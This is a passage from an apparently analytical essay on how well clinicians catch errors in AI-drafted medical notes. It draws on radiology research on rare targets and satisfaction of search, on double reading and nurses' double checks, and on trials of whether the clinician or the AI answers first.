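Their results don't fit a pure change of criterion either. The laboratory figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.8. If only the criterion had changed, false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10% as the hit rate fell from 88% to 70%, but in the clinic they were 20%. With only 50 healthy cases, the difference could be due to chance, and pooling 14 radiologists with different criteria makes their d′ look lower than it is. The difference could also mean that the radiologists searched less thoroughly in the clinic.

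The effect of rarity on sign-off is hard to predict because it seems to depend on feedback. In many laboratory studies, participants are told after every trial whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted the criterion more in those studies than in ones without feedback. Being told repeatedly that there was nothing to find may teach people to expect nothing. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found that without feedback, rarity did not reliably increase misses and instead produced more false alarms. People who seldom see a clear target may start to count doubtful cases as targets.

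Clinicians rarely learn whether a draft they signed was wrong, so the laboratory figures probably overstate how much more often they miss errors when errors are rare. As drafts improve, some clinicians may also start correcting wording they used to accept, which would keep the edit rate up without catching more errors. But the Boston radiologists also worked without case-by-case feedback and still missed far more cancers in routine work, so the effect can occur without feedback.

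Higher stakes only partly offset the tendency to miss rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports experiments in which people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had more influence.

### Stopping too early

Reviewers can also miss errors because they never reach them. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner, which researchers describe as a lower quitting threshold. A reviewer who did this with a draft would read the first paragraph carefully and skim the rest. If a reviewer reads 70% of the statements and catches 62% of the errors among them, the overall detection rate is 43%. Being more suspicious would not help the reviewer catch errors in the unread statements.

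Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list three explanations for misses at low prevalence: early quitting, the stricter criterion, and weaker guidance, which means that the eyes are less drawn to features of a target that seldom appears. They also review attempts to make people search more thoroughly, several of which failed. Showing searchers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at didn't reduce the effect, nor did making them wait before answering. Early quitting can't be the whole explanation if such measures fail. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also argues against early quitting as the explanation for displays that keep changing. A rule that clinicians must keep a draft open for 30 seconds, or scroll to the end before signing, might therefore do little.

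Speed alone is also a poor sign of careless reading. The English mammography readers became about 25% faster over a long session without finding fewer cancers. Skipping parts of a document is a bigger worry, and the question marks left in some of Zhou's signed notes suggest that parts do go unread.

### How rare errors in drafts are

All of these experiments used images. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) treats overlooking a typo and overlooking a cyclist as the same kind of failure, in which people look at something without seeing it. If this is right, the findings should carry over to text at least roughly. But a radiologist looks for one disease, while a clinician reading a draft looks for anything that might be wrong, so it isn't obvious which prevalence should govern the clinician's criterion.

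Nearly a third of the notes in Fox and colleagues' audit were flawed, but only 1.47% of the sentences in Asgari and colleagues' study had invented content. If clinicians judge each sentence separately, the error rate they face is close to the one in the bottom row of the table above, even when a third of their notes contain an error.

How often a particular kind of error occurs may matter more than either figure. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed data from a mobile phone game in which players search X-rayed luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The abstract of *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports a logarithmic relationship between frequency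 and detection, so each halving of an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

The players found items regularly but still missed the rarest ones. Clinicians could likewise miss rare errors even if they often correct common ones. A clinician who shortens a wordy paragraph in every other draft stays in the habit of looking for wordiness, but may see a dangerously wrong dose only once a year.

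Rarity probably doesn't explain all the errors that clinicians miss. In Biro's simulation, four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained an error. At that rate, an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 who weighed misses and false alarms equally would catch about 65% of errors, but the physicians caught about a third. They may have expected fewer errors than there were, but it seems more likely that they found these errors hard to recognise or didn't look for them. Where rarity is the cause, planting errors in ordinary work can help by making errors more common, but only if the planted errors resemble real ones.

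### Whether better drafts make review less safe

If people miss more errors when errors are rare, a more accurate model could in theory make the signed documents worse. For this to happen, the miss rate has to grow by a larger factor than the draft error rate shrinks. Suppose that each draft contains at most one error:

| Situation | Drafts with an error | Errors caught | Errors left per 1,000 signed drafts |
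| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| Much better model, detection rate halves | 2% | 30% | 14 |
| Much better model, nobody reads the drafts | 2% | 0% | 20 |
| Older model, excellent review | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| Somewhat better model, review slips | 4% | 60% | 16 |

In the first two rows, the residual error rate falls from 4% to 1.4%, even though reviewers catch only half as large a share of the errors. This is because the draft error rate falls by a factor of 5, from 10% to 2%, while the miss rate rises by a factor of only 1.75, from 40% to 70%. Even if clinicians stopped reading the newer model's drafts, 2% of the signed documents would contain an error, half the rate with the older model.

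In the last two rows, the better model leaves more errors after sign-off. The draft error rate falls by a factor of 2.5, but the miss rate quadruples from 10% to 40%. This can happen only where review was already good, because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. If reviewers already miss two thirds of errors, as Biro's physicians did, their miss rate can grow by a factor of 1.5 at most, so any model that cuts their draft errors by more than a third will leave fewer errors after sign-off. The transcriptionists in Zhou's study missed only 9% of clinically significant errors, so their miss rate could grow elevenfold. At a hospital with reviewers that good, a rising miss rate could outweigh a much larger drop in draft errors.

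As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them, but the measured increases are mostly too small to raise the total number missed. Cancer was one-fiftieth as common in routine work in Boston as in the laboratory, and the miss rate was 2.5 times as high, so missed cancers fell from 60 to 3 per 1,000 cases read. In the 2005 experiment, prevalence also fell by a factor of 50, and the miss rate roughly quadrupled. The luggage game comes closest to an exception, because players missed the rarest items about nine times as often as the more common ones. But each group covers a wide range of frequencies, so we can't tell from these averages whether making a particular item rarer would have led to more misses in total.

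Signal detection theory predicts that more accurate drafts can lead to more missed errors, but only when errors are extremely common. For an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, reducing wrong statements from 50% to 35% raises the number missed from 79 to 86 per 1,000 statements. When errors are rarer, this reviewer needs stronger evidence to flag a statement, and here the higher miss rate outweighs the drop in errors. Below about 35%, further improvement reduces the number missed, and clinical drafts are far below that level.

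Better drafts make reviewing less productive. A clinician finds an error in about one of every 17 drafts from the older model (first row of the table) and one in 167 from the better model (second row). The better model's drafts are more likely to be right, but the clinician's review adds little to their accuracy. At some point, clinicians might do more good by spending the time differently, for instance by checking only medication and allergies against the chart. Whether that point has arrived depends on the errors that would get through without a full review.

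An organisation may also respond to better drafts by using more of them, so total errors can rise even as the error rate falls. At 40 errors per 1,000 drafts, a set of 10,000 signed drafts contains 400 errors. At 14 per 1,000, a set of 30,000 contains 420. The higher total isn't necessarily a loss, since clinicians would otherwise have written the additional documents themselves and made their own mistakes.

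The remaining errors may also be more serious. Suppose that 5% of the 40 errors the older model leaves per 1,000 drafts could cause serious harm, which is 2 per 1,000. If the better model mostly eliminates harmless slips, serious errors might make up 20% of the remaining 14, or 2.8 per 1,000. Serious errors would then have increased even though the total fell by almost two thirds. This is plausible if models get better at spelling drug names before they get better at recognising emergencies, and reviewers are also less likely to notice the subtle errors that remain. A hospital that changes models would need to audit serious errors separately, because neither the total nor the detection rate would show whether they had increased.

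## Why finding one error can hide the next

Readers sometimes miss an abnormality because they have just found another one. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review of errors in reading mammograms, describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. The mammogram showed that tumour, and a later CT scan revealed a second one in the left breast. Doctors then rechecked the mammogram and found a sign of the left tumour that had been missed in the first reading.

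One case can't prove that the first tumour distracted anyone from the second, because the sign of the second may have been too faint to catch anyway. To find out, researchers need to know how often readers detect the same abnormality when nothing else is wrong with the image.

### The added nodule

According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), W. J. Tuddenham suggested in 1962 that radiologists become satisfied once they find something that gives the image a meaning, and then stop looking too soon. He recommended that they search each film in a fixed order, such as left to right. Nobody tested his explanation for about 30 years.

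In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) found a way to measure the effect. They took chest films that already had abnormalities and made second versions with a simulated nodule, a small round spot that can be a sign of cancer. The nodule never overlapped the original abnormality, so the abnormality was identical in both versions. They analysed only what readers reported about the original abnormality. Readers were significantly less accurate when the nodule was there.

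Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, repeated the experiment with digital images. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The researchers also reanalysed their earlier experiments with the same methods. The table counts every report, however unsure the reader was:

| | Without the nodule | With the nodule |
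| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier experiments: original abnormalities reported | 60% | 52% |
| Earlier experiments: false alarms about other abnormalities | 33% | 25% |
| 2015 experiment: original abnormalities reported | 47% | 40% |
| 2015 experiment: false alarms about other abnormalities | 17% | 12% |

In 2015, the nodule made readers more reluctant to report anything else, but no worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones. This is a shift in the criterion, like the one that rare targets produce. The earlier readers had also become more reluctant, but they were less accurate as well. Among the reports they were most confident about, correct ones fell from 44% to 39%, while false alarms did not fall. The researchers don't know why the effect changed, though they suspect changes in how radiologists train and work.

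An unreported abnormality is a miss for the patient whether or not the reader noticed it. But telling readers to look for longer won't help if they noticed the abnormality and decided not to mention it.

### Whether readers stop too early

In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten readers, who spent as long on films with two lesions as on films with one or none. If Tuddenham was right, they should have finished sooner when a film had an extra abnormality to find. In a typical inspection of 46 seconds, readers found the added nodule after 18 seconds and the original abnormality after 25. The nodule again made them less accurate.

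In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues recorded where 20 radiologists looked. The radiologists looked at the area of an abnormality for an average of 9.4 seconds when they missed it on a film with a nodule, and for 9.5 seconds before reporting it on a film without a nodule. The study used only ten films, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the radiologists missed abnormalities because they stopped searching before reaching them.

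A reader who looks at an abnormality and doesn't report it may have failed to recognise it or considered and dismissed it. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum and colleagues had 20 readers describe aloud what they were looking at. According to Adamo and colleagues, the descriptions suggested that readers more often failed to recognise the abnormality than dismissed it. That doesn't fit easily with the 2015 result, where readers recognised abnormalities as well as before but reported fewer. Talking aloud also reduced misses, perhaps because it made readers more deliberate.

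Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) renew the argument for early stopping in *Satisfaction of search*. They point out that the total time includes time spent examining and reporting the first abnormality, so an unchanged total can conceal a shorter search of everything else. A 2013 study of chest CT scans, which consist of many separate slices, found this pattern. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the others.

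Hollingworth and colleagues then had 60 volunteers with no medical training search photographs of forests for faint faces, some easy to spot and others camouflaged. The volunteers found 58% of the camouflaged faces that appeared alone, but only 48% when the same photograph also contained an easy face. Among 18 radiologists, the figures were 69% and 50%. When volunteers missed a camouflaged face, they had searched for 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, but 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one, not counting the time they spent reporting the easy face. Volunteers who usually searched longer after finding an easy face also found more of the camouflaged ones.

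This is good evidence that participants stopped early in that task, although doing so was partly sensible. A third of the photographs with an easy face also had a camouflaged one, compared with half of those without an easy face. Participants who sensed this had reason to move on sooner after finding an easy face.

### Similar targets, memory and a statistical artefact

Laboratory psychologists call the effect "subsequent search misses", a name that doesn't imply satisfaction is the cause. Adamo and colleagues review two other explanations, one of which is that people who have just found a target look for more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed the second item more often when it differed from the first. They missed it least often when the two were identical, but the effect persisted even then, so looking for similar targets can't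 be the only cause.

The other explanation is that a found target keeps taking up attention and memory, which leaves less for the rest of the search. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first one vanished as soon as they found it. Clutter around a target also made people more likely to miss it when it was the second target, but not when it was the only one.

Some of the laboratory effect is an artefact of how trials are counted. Researchers often count only the trials in which a person found the easy target first. This excludes trials in which the harder target happened to be conspicuous and was found first, so the remaining trials are harder than average. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) corrected for this in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, and the effect was no longer significant in two of their own data sets.

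Hollingworth and colleagues applied the same correction. By the usual count, their volunteers found 46% of camouflaged faces after finding an easy one, 12 points below the 58% for faces that appeared alone. The corrected method predicts 55% if finding one face does not affect finding the other, so about 3 of the 12 points were an artefact of the usual count and the other 9 were a real effect.

The effect seems to be real but modest, and it probably has several causes whose importance depends on the task. On chest films, readers usually look at the abnormality they miss, but in simple laboratory displays of scattered letters, people never look at about half the targets they miss.

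### What the effect would mean for a draft

Suppose a visit note opens with a clumsy, repetitive paragraph and later gives a dose as 50 mg where the chart says 5 mg. The clinician rewrites the paragraph. If satisfaction of search applies to text, the clinician is now less likely to catch the wrong dose than if the opening had been well written. The explanations differ on what else should happen:

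| Explanation | Expected behaviour after the rewrite |
| --- | --- |
| Early stopping | The clinician spends less time on the rest of the note and opens the chart less often |
| Stricter criterion | The clinician questions fewer statements of any kind, so false alarms fall along with correct catches |
| Bias towards similar errors | The clinician notices more clumsy wording and fewer wrong facts |
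| Memory load | The clinician is distracted only briefly, because the fault disappears once it is corrected |

A nodule stays on the X-ray after the radiologist reports it, whereas an editor removes each error from a draft on finding it. If finding one error hides the next mainly because of memory load, the effect should be weaker in drafts than on X-rays. But if it happens because readers stop searching early, removing the errors they find won't prevent it.

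Text also differs from images in a way that could reverse the effect. An error in a draft suggests that the model that wrote it is unreliable, whereas a nodule on an X-ray doesn't suggest that the machine is. A clinician who finds the wrong patient's name may read the rest more suspiciously, and would be right to. In Fox and colleagues' audit, the flawed notes averaged 1.5 errors each, compared with the roughly 1.25 expected if the same number of errors had fallen at random across all the notes. A note with one error is therefore more likely than other notes to contain another.

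Clumsy wording is a weaker warning of other errors than a factual mistake is, because a model can write badly and still get the dose right. I therefore expect a style fault to hide a factual error more often than one factual error hides another.

The order of the errors probably matters too, because people mostly read from top to bottom. A reviewer who stops early would be more likely to miss a wrong dose below the clumsy paragraph than one above it. Similarly, *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) found that programmers reviewing each other's code leave more comments on files higher in the list. Fading attention is one possible reason, but those files may also contain more problems.

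### The missing experiment

Berbaum's design would work well with drafts. Researchers would prepare four versions of each draft, containing only a subtle error, only an obvious fault, both, or neither. They would randomly assign each clinician one version of each draft, and place the obvious fault before the subtle error in some drafts and after it in others. The main result would be how often clinicians catch the subtle error with and without the obvious fault. The two versions without the subtle error would show whether clinicians also raise fewer false alarms after fixing the obvious fault. Records of how clinicians scroll and which parts of the chart they open would help show whether they stop looking early or need stronger evidence before they call something an error.

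If clinicians catch a third of subtle errors in otherwise clean drafts, and an obvious fault lowers this rate by 10 percentage points, the experiment would need about 310 independent readings of each version containing the subtle error to detect the drop with 80% power. Biro and colleagues had 80 readings of erroneous drafts in total.

No published study of proofreading, code review or clinical text appears to have compared how often people catch the same error with and without another one nearby. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* mixed spelling, grammar and meaning errors but did not make this comparison. Its participants overlooked 39% of errors in unmarked passages but failed to correct only 7% when the errors were marked. Noticing an error was much harder than fixing it, so anything that draws attention away could matter a great deal.

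In the closest test, *Primers or Reminders*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 software developers to review one of two short programs, each with three planted bugs. Two bugs were of the same type and the third was different. A random half of the developers saw a comment from an earlier reviewer pointing out one of the matching bugs.

| Bug still to be found | Developers who saw the comment | Developers who did not |
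| --- | --- | --- |
| First program, same type as the marked bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First program, different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second program, same type as the marked bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second program, different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

In the first program, the comment was about a type of bug that reviewers don't usually look for, and it made them far more likely to find the other bug of that type. Reviewers who saw a comment found the different type of bug less often in both programs, but neither drop was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments are helpful reminders, and that any distraction would be trivial even in a larger sample.

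The first conclusion is well supported for unfamiliar bugs, but the second goes too far. Across both programs, 63% of the developers who saw the comment found the different bug, compared with 71% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for this 9-point difference runs from a loss of about 29 points to a gain of about 11, so an effect as large as the one in radiology could easily be present.

The experiment also differs from Berbaum's because the marked bug was in the program for both groups, so developers without the comment could find it themselves and be distracted by it. Developers with the comment were shown the bug, which may not produce the same feeling of having done the job as finding it themselves.

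### What a heavily edited draft reveals

Even without satisfaction of search, edits would be weak evidence that a clinician has checked a draft. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left most of the wrong abbreviation expansions in place.

An edit is weak evidence that a clinician checked the draft against the chart. Suppose clinicians check half of their drafts this way and only skim the other half for style. If they edit 90% of the drafts they check and 75% of those they skim, the probability that an edited draft was checked is 55%, barely more than the 50% for all drafts. If satisfaction of search applies to text, heavy rewriting could even make it more likely that a factual error remains.

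The type of edit is better evidence that a clinician checked a draft than the number of edits. Suppose that clinicians check half of their drafts and skim the rest, and that they add a fact found only in the chart to 30% of the drafts they check and to 2% of those they skim, where they happen to remember it. There is then a 94% probability that a draft with such an addition was checked. But a clinician may open the chart to look up one missing blood result and never compare the doses.

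## What a second or blinded reader adds

A hospital that doesn't want to rely on one clinician's reading of an AI draft can have a second clinician review the same draft, or have the first write down the main facts and the plan before opening it. Both are meant to produce a judgement that isn't influenced by an earlier mistake. Radiologists have used second readers for decades, nurses double-check medicines, and a few trials have varied whether the clinician or the AI answers first.

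### Ways to combine two readers

"Double reading" can mean several things, and Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, list about a dozen variants. Four of them would make sense for drafts:

| Arrangement | What the second reader sees | What happens when the two differ | Equivalent for an AI draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent reading | Only the original material | A finding by either reader counts | Two clinicians correct separate copies, and all their corrections go in |
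| Independent reading with arbitration | Only the original material | A third person decides | Someone checks each disputed statement against the chart |
| Unblinded second reading | The first reader's result as well | The second reader or a third person decides | A colleague reads the version that the first clinician edited |
| Consensus reading | The same material at the same time | The two discuss it | Two clinicians go through the draft together |

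If two readers miss errors independently of each other, an error survives only when both miss it. With detection rates d₁ and d₂, the pair's detection rate is

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

Two reviewers who each catch 33% of errors would together catch 55%. But they probably won't miss errors independently, because some errors are hard for everyone. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. For two equally good readers with detection rate d, the pair catches

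d + d(1 − d)(1 − r)

If two readers each catch 33% of errors (d = 0.33) and their detections are uncorrelated (r = 0), the second reader adds 22 percentage points, bringing the total caught to 55%. If the correlation is 0.5, the second reader adds only 11 points, for a total of 44%.

Readers' misses can be correlated even if the readers never speak to each other. In the paediatric discharge trial, clinicians removed 82% of the unsupported additions and corrected 27% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations, or 55% of these errors overall. If a second, equally good clinician had reviewed the same drafts, and misses were independent within each type of error, the pair would have caught 97% of the additions and 47% of the abbreviations, or 72% overall. Assuming independence across all the errors, at the combined rate of 55%, would predict 79%. The actual gain would be smaller because many of the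 second clinician's catches would be additions that the first had also caught.

### How correlated radiologists' misses are

Geijer and Geijer's review covers 46 studies and leaves out mammography. Several of the studies give detection rates for one reader and for two, which is enough to estimate the correlation. The table shows four of them, and its last two columns follow from the two detection rates if the readers in each study were equally good:

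| Task | One reader | Two readers | Two readers with independent misses | Implied correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 33% | 46% | 55% | 0.41 |
| Lung nodules on CT | 50% | 63% | 75% | 0.48 |
| Lung nodules on low-dose CT | 64% | 79% | 87% | 0.35 |
| Breast MRI | 80% | 91% | 96% | 0.31 |

The two nodule studies had only 20 and 9 patients, so these figures are rough. Three other studies imply correlations between 0.30 and 0.48. In a study of small-bowel X-rays, however, double reading raised the detection rate only from 66% to 68%, which implies a correlation of about 0.9. If misses in drafts were as correlated as those in the table, a second reviewer would raise a detection rate of 33% to between 44% and 48%. This gain is useful, but the pair would still miss more than half of the errors.

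Adding readers also increases false alarms. On the chest X-rays, the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged rose from 8% to 13%, and on breast MRI from 12% to 19%. When pairs read the chest X-rays together instead of separately, false alarms stayed at 8%, but the pairs found only 37% of the cancers. In a study of barium enemas (X-rays of the bowel), reading together found no more disease than reading alone and still raised false alarms from 9% to 14%. Two clinicians discussing a draft are therefore a poor substitute for two separate reviews, perhaps because one reader sometimes talks the other out of a correct finding.

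A third reader can settle disagreements. In a 1978 study of 100 chest X-rays, a third radiologist read the disputed films without knowing what the dispute was about and made the final decision. This cut errors by 37%. Arbitration could take much less work for drafts, because many disputes are about facts that someone can look up. For example, if one reviewer changes 50 mg to 5 mg and the other doesn't, the arbitrator can check the prescription.

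### Breast screening

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The English programme adds arbitration, and Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, report its results for 1,119,191 women, drawn from the trial that tested reversed reading orders:

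| | First reader | After second reader and arbitration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women recalled | 58,863 (5.3%) | 45,768 (4.1%) |
| Cancers detected | 8,783 | 9,656 |

The second reader and the arbitrators together added 873 cancers, or 0.78 per 1,000 women, while recalling 22% fewer women. The gain in cancers is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the first reader gets no credit for cancers they flagged but the arbitrators dismissed, which went undetected at screening. Earlier research found that the cancers only the second reader catches tend to be smaller and of lower grade, and some might never have caused harm.

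Each additional cancer took about 1,280 second readings to find. A programme may reasonably do that much extra reading to find a cancer, but few clinics would do it to correct a wrong date in a letter.

### When the second reader knows the first result

The English centres differed in whether the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which let Cooper and colleagues compare the two policies. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases if they were blinded and 33.0% if they were not. When the first reader had not recalled her, blinding made almost no difference. Unblinded second readers seem to have copied some recall decisions, and because both readers then agreed, those cases could skip arbitration.

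After arbitration, centres with blinded readers recalled 3.96% of women, compared with 4.16% at other centres. They detected about as many cancers, with almost the same sensitivity (82.4% and 82.6%). The difference in recalls is not good evidence for blinding, because first readers also recalled fewer women at the blinded centres, and first readers have no earlier decision to influence them at any centre.

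A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues describe found a larger effect. In that programme, either reader could order a recall without arbitration. Sensitivity was 83.1% with blinded second readers and 75.5% with unblinded ones, and recall rates were 3.3% and 2.9%. The two studies suggest that blinding matters most where nobody reviews disagreements, but both are observational, and the Dutch readers may have differed in other ways.

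The natural way to add a second reviewer for drafts is to send them the version the first has edited. The second reviewer then sees cleaner text and knows a colleague has approved it. If the Dutch result carries over, that knowledge would make the second review less effective. Giving both reviewers the original draft avoids this problem, but they will correct many of the same things, and someone has to merge the two versions.

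### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested whether AI can replace some second readings. It randomised 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with an AI system that scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10.

The AI replaced the second radiologist, but not the first, for mammograms that scored 1 to 9, about nine in ten. According to Lång and colleagues, mammograms that scored 10 still went to two radiologists, and the second could see the first one's assessment, as in the control group. All the readers in the AI group knew the score before they began. For scores of 8 or more, they also saw marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the image without them. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group.

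The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from 2026, gives the detection rates for all participants:

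| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI, so the AI group met that standard, but the trial didn't establish that AI reduces them.

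Sensitivity is detected cancers divided by detected plus interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if no woman is spared an interval cancer. With 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, sensitivity would have reached 78% even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Without screening, some of the additional cancers might have surfaced only years later, and others perhaps never.

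MASAI is still strong evidence that a second human reading of every case isn't necessary if a good AI system picks out the risky ones. In earlier studies of the same AI version, the roughly one-tenth of mammograms given the top score included 87–90% of the cancers that screening had found. A hospital could copy this by scoring its drafts for risk and sending only the top tenth to a second clinician. This would work only if the score ranked drafts by risk of error about as well as the AI ranks mammograms by risk of cancer, and MASAI provides no evidence on that.

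The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing which mammograms get two readers from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read without seeing the AI's results. Any mammogram above a set score went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it. One radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or slightly more (relative rate 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI can therefore work as a second reader whether or not the radiologist sees its result first, at least when it is about as accurate as a radiologist.

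### Nurses' double checks

Checking a draft against a chart is more like double-checking a medicine against a written order, as nurses do, than like reading a mammogram. A randomised simulation compared single checks with independent double checks. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals handled 1,160 doses with planted errors.

| | Errors caught by a single check | Errors caught by an independent double check |
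| --- | --- | --- |
| All nurses | 66% | 78% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% |
| More experienced | 63% | 83% |

If their misses had been independent, two nurses who each catch 66% of errors should together have caught 89%. Reduced effort explains some of the shortfall, and correlated misses probably do too. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair, presumably because they expected the second nurse to catch what they missed. Their doing better alone is odd, though, so the contrast between the two groups may be partly luck.

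If reviewers put in less effort because they know someone else is also checking, adding a second reviewer may not catch any more errors. For example, two reviewers might each catch 33% of errors alone but only 18% when paired. Together they would then catch 33%, the same as one reviewer working alone, even if their misses were independent.

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, simulated the care of an adult with sepsis. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, reports that nurses checking alone noticed a wrong vial in 54% of cases, while pairs noticed it in every case. Single nurses noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight in 9% of cases and pairs in 33%, so most pairs still missed the error that required a calculation.

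Nurses followed the rules in these simulations, but they rarely do on real wards. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues at a children's hospital whose policy required independent checks for most medicines. Nurses double-checked more than 90% of these doses, but only about 1% of the checks were independent. The rest were "primed", meaning the first nurse told the second something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. The comparison is weak because only 231 of the 3,563 doses had no complete double check, but it gives no sign that primed checks help.

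Nurses in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* described a lack of staff and time for second checks, and many thought them pointless for familiar medicines. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", which will usually be correct.

A clinician who signs an AI draft is much like a primed second checker, because the clinician sees the draft's answer before looking at anything else. Another clinician who reads the signed text would also be primed.

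Westbrook's observations also included medicines for which a second check was optional. There were 29 errors per 100 doses when nurses chose to have one, compared with 37 when they didn't. Radiology has a similar pattern. When Norwegian radiologists chose CT scans for a colleague to re-read, the second reading led to clinically important changes in 14% of abdominal scans and 9% of chest scans, whereas a large American programme that selected scans at random found that 2.7% of reports should change. The definitions differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but people seem to have some sense of when they need help. That sense is least useful for plausible errors, because a clinician who finds nothing odd in a draft has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

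### Whether the clinician or the AI should go first

A clinician can also read independently of the AI by answering before seeing its results. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers, then saw the AI's and could revise their answers.

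Those eight changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and when they disagreed with the AI, they changed their minds about 5% of the time. Their final answers were right 90% of the time, compared with 91% for the radiologists who saw the AI's results first and 94% for the AI alone. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

The overall accuracy hides two opposite effects, which show up in the findings that radiologists usually agree on:

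| | AI shown first | Radiologist answers first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first seems to have made radiologists slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. If these figures were exact, answering first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. But the 66% has a standard error of 4 points, and the two groups were different people. Clinicians may also reasonably accept several needless corrections to avoid one missed overdose. Still, making people hold on to their own answers helps only if those answers are better than the AI's when the two differ.

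Physicians in a more recent trial were much more willing to revise. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, either seeing its analysis first or giving their own first. They scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). Without AI, they scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

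Among the physicians who answered first, the score on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. One likely reason is that the system set out where the two analyses agreed and differed and criticised each diagnosis, rather than only displaying its own answer, and the physicians had to revise or confirm theirs. Committing to an answer early therefore doesn't have to make people stubborn. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians also answered first and still corrected many of their wrong answers.

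Neither order is clearly better for the final answer. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so agreeing with it tended to improve their scores. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong, which is when a review has to work. The evidence on that is modest: the small difference among the veterinary radiologists, an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which laypeople who answered first relied less on wrong advice, and the finding that people who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers.

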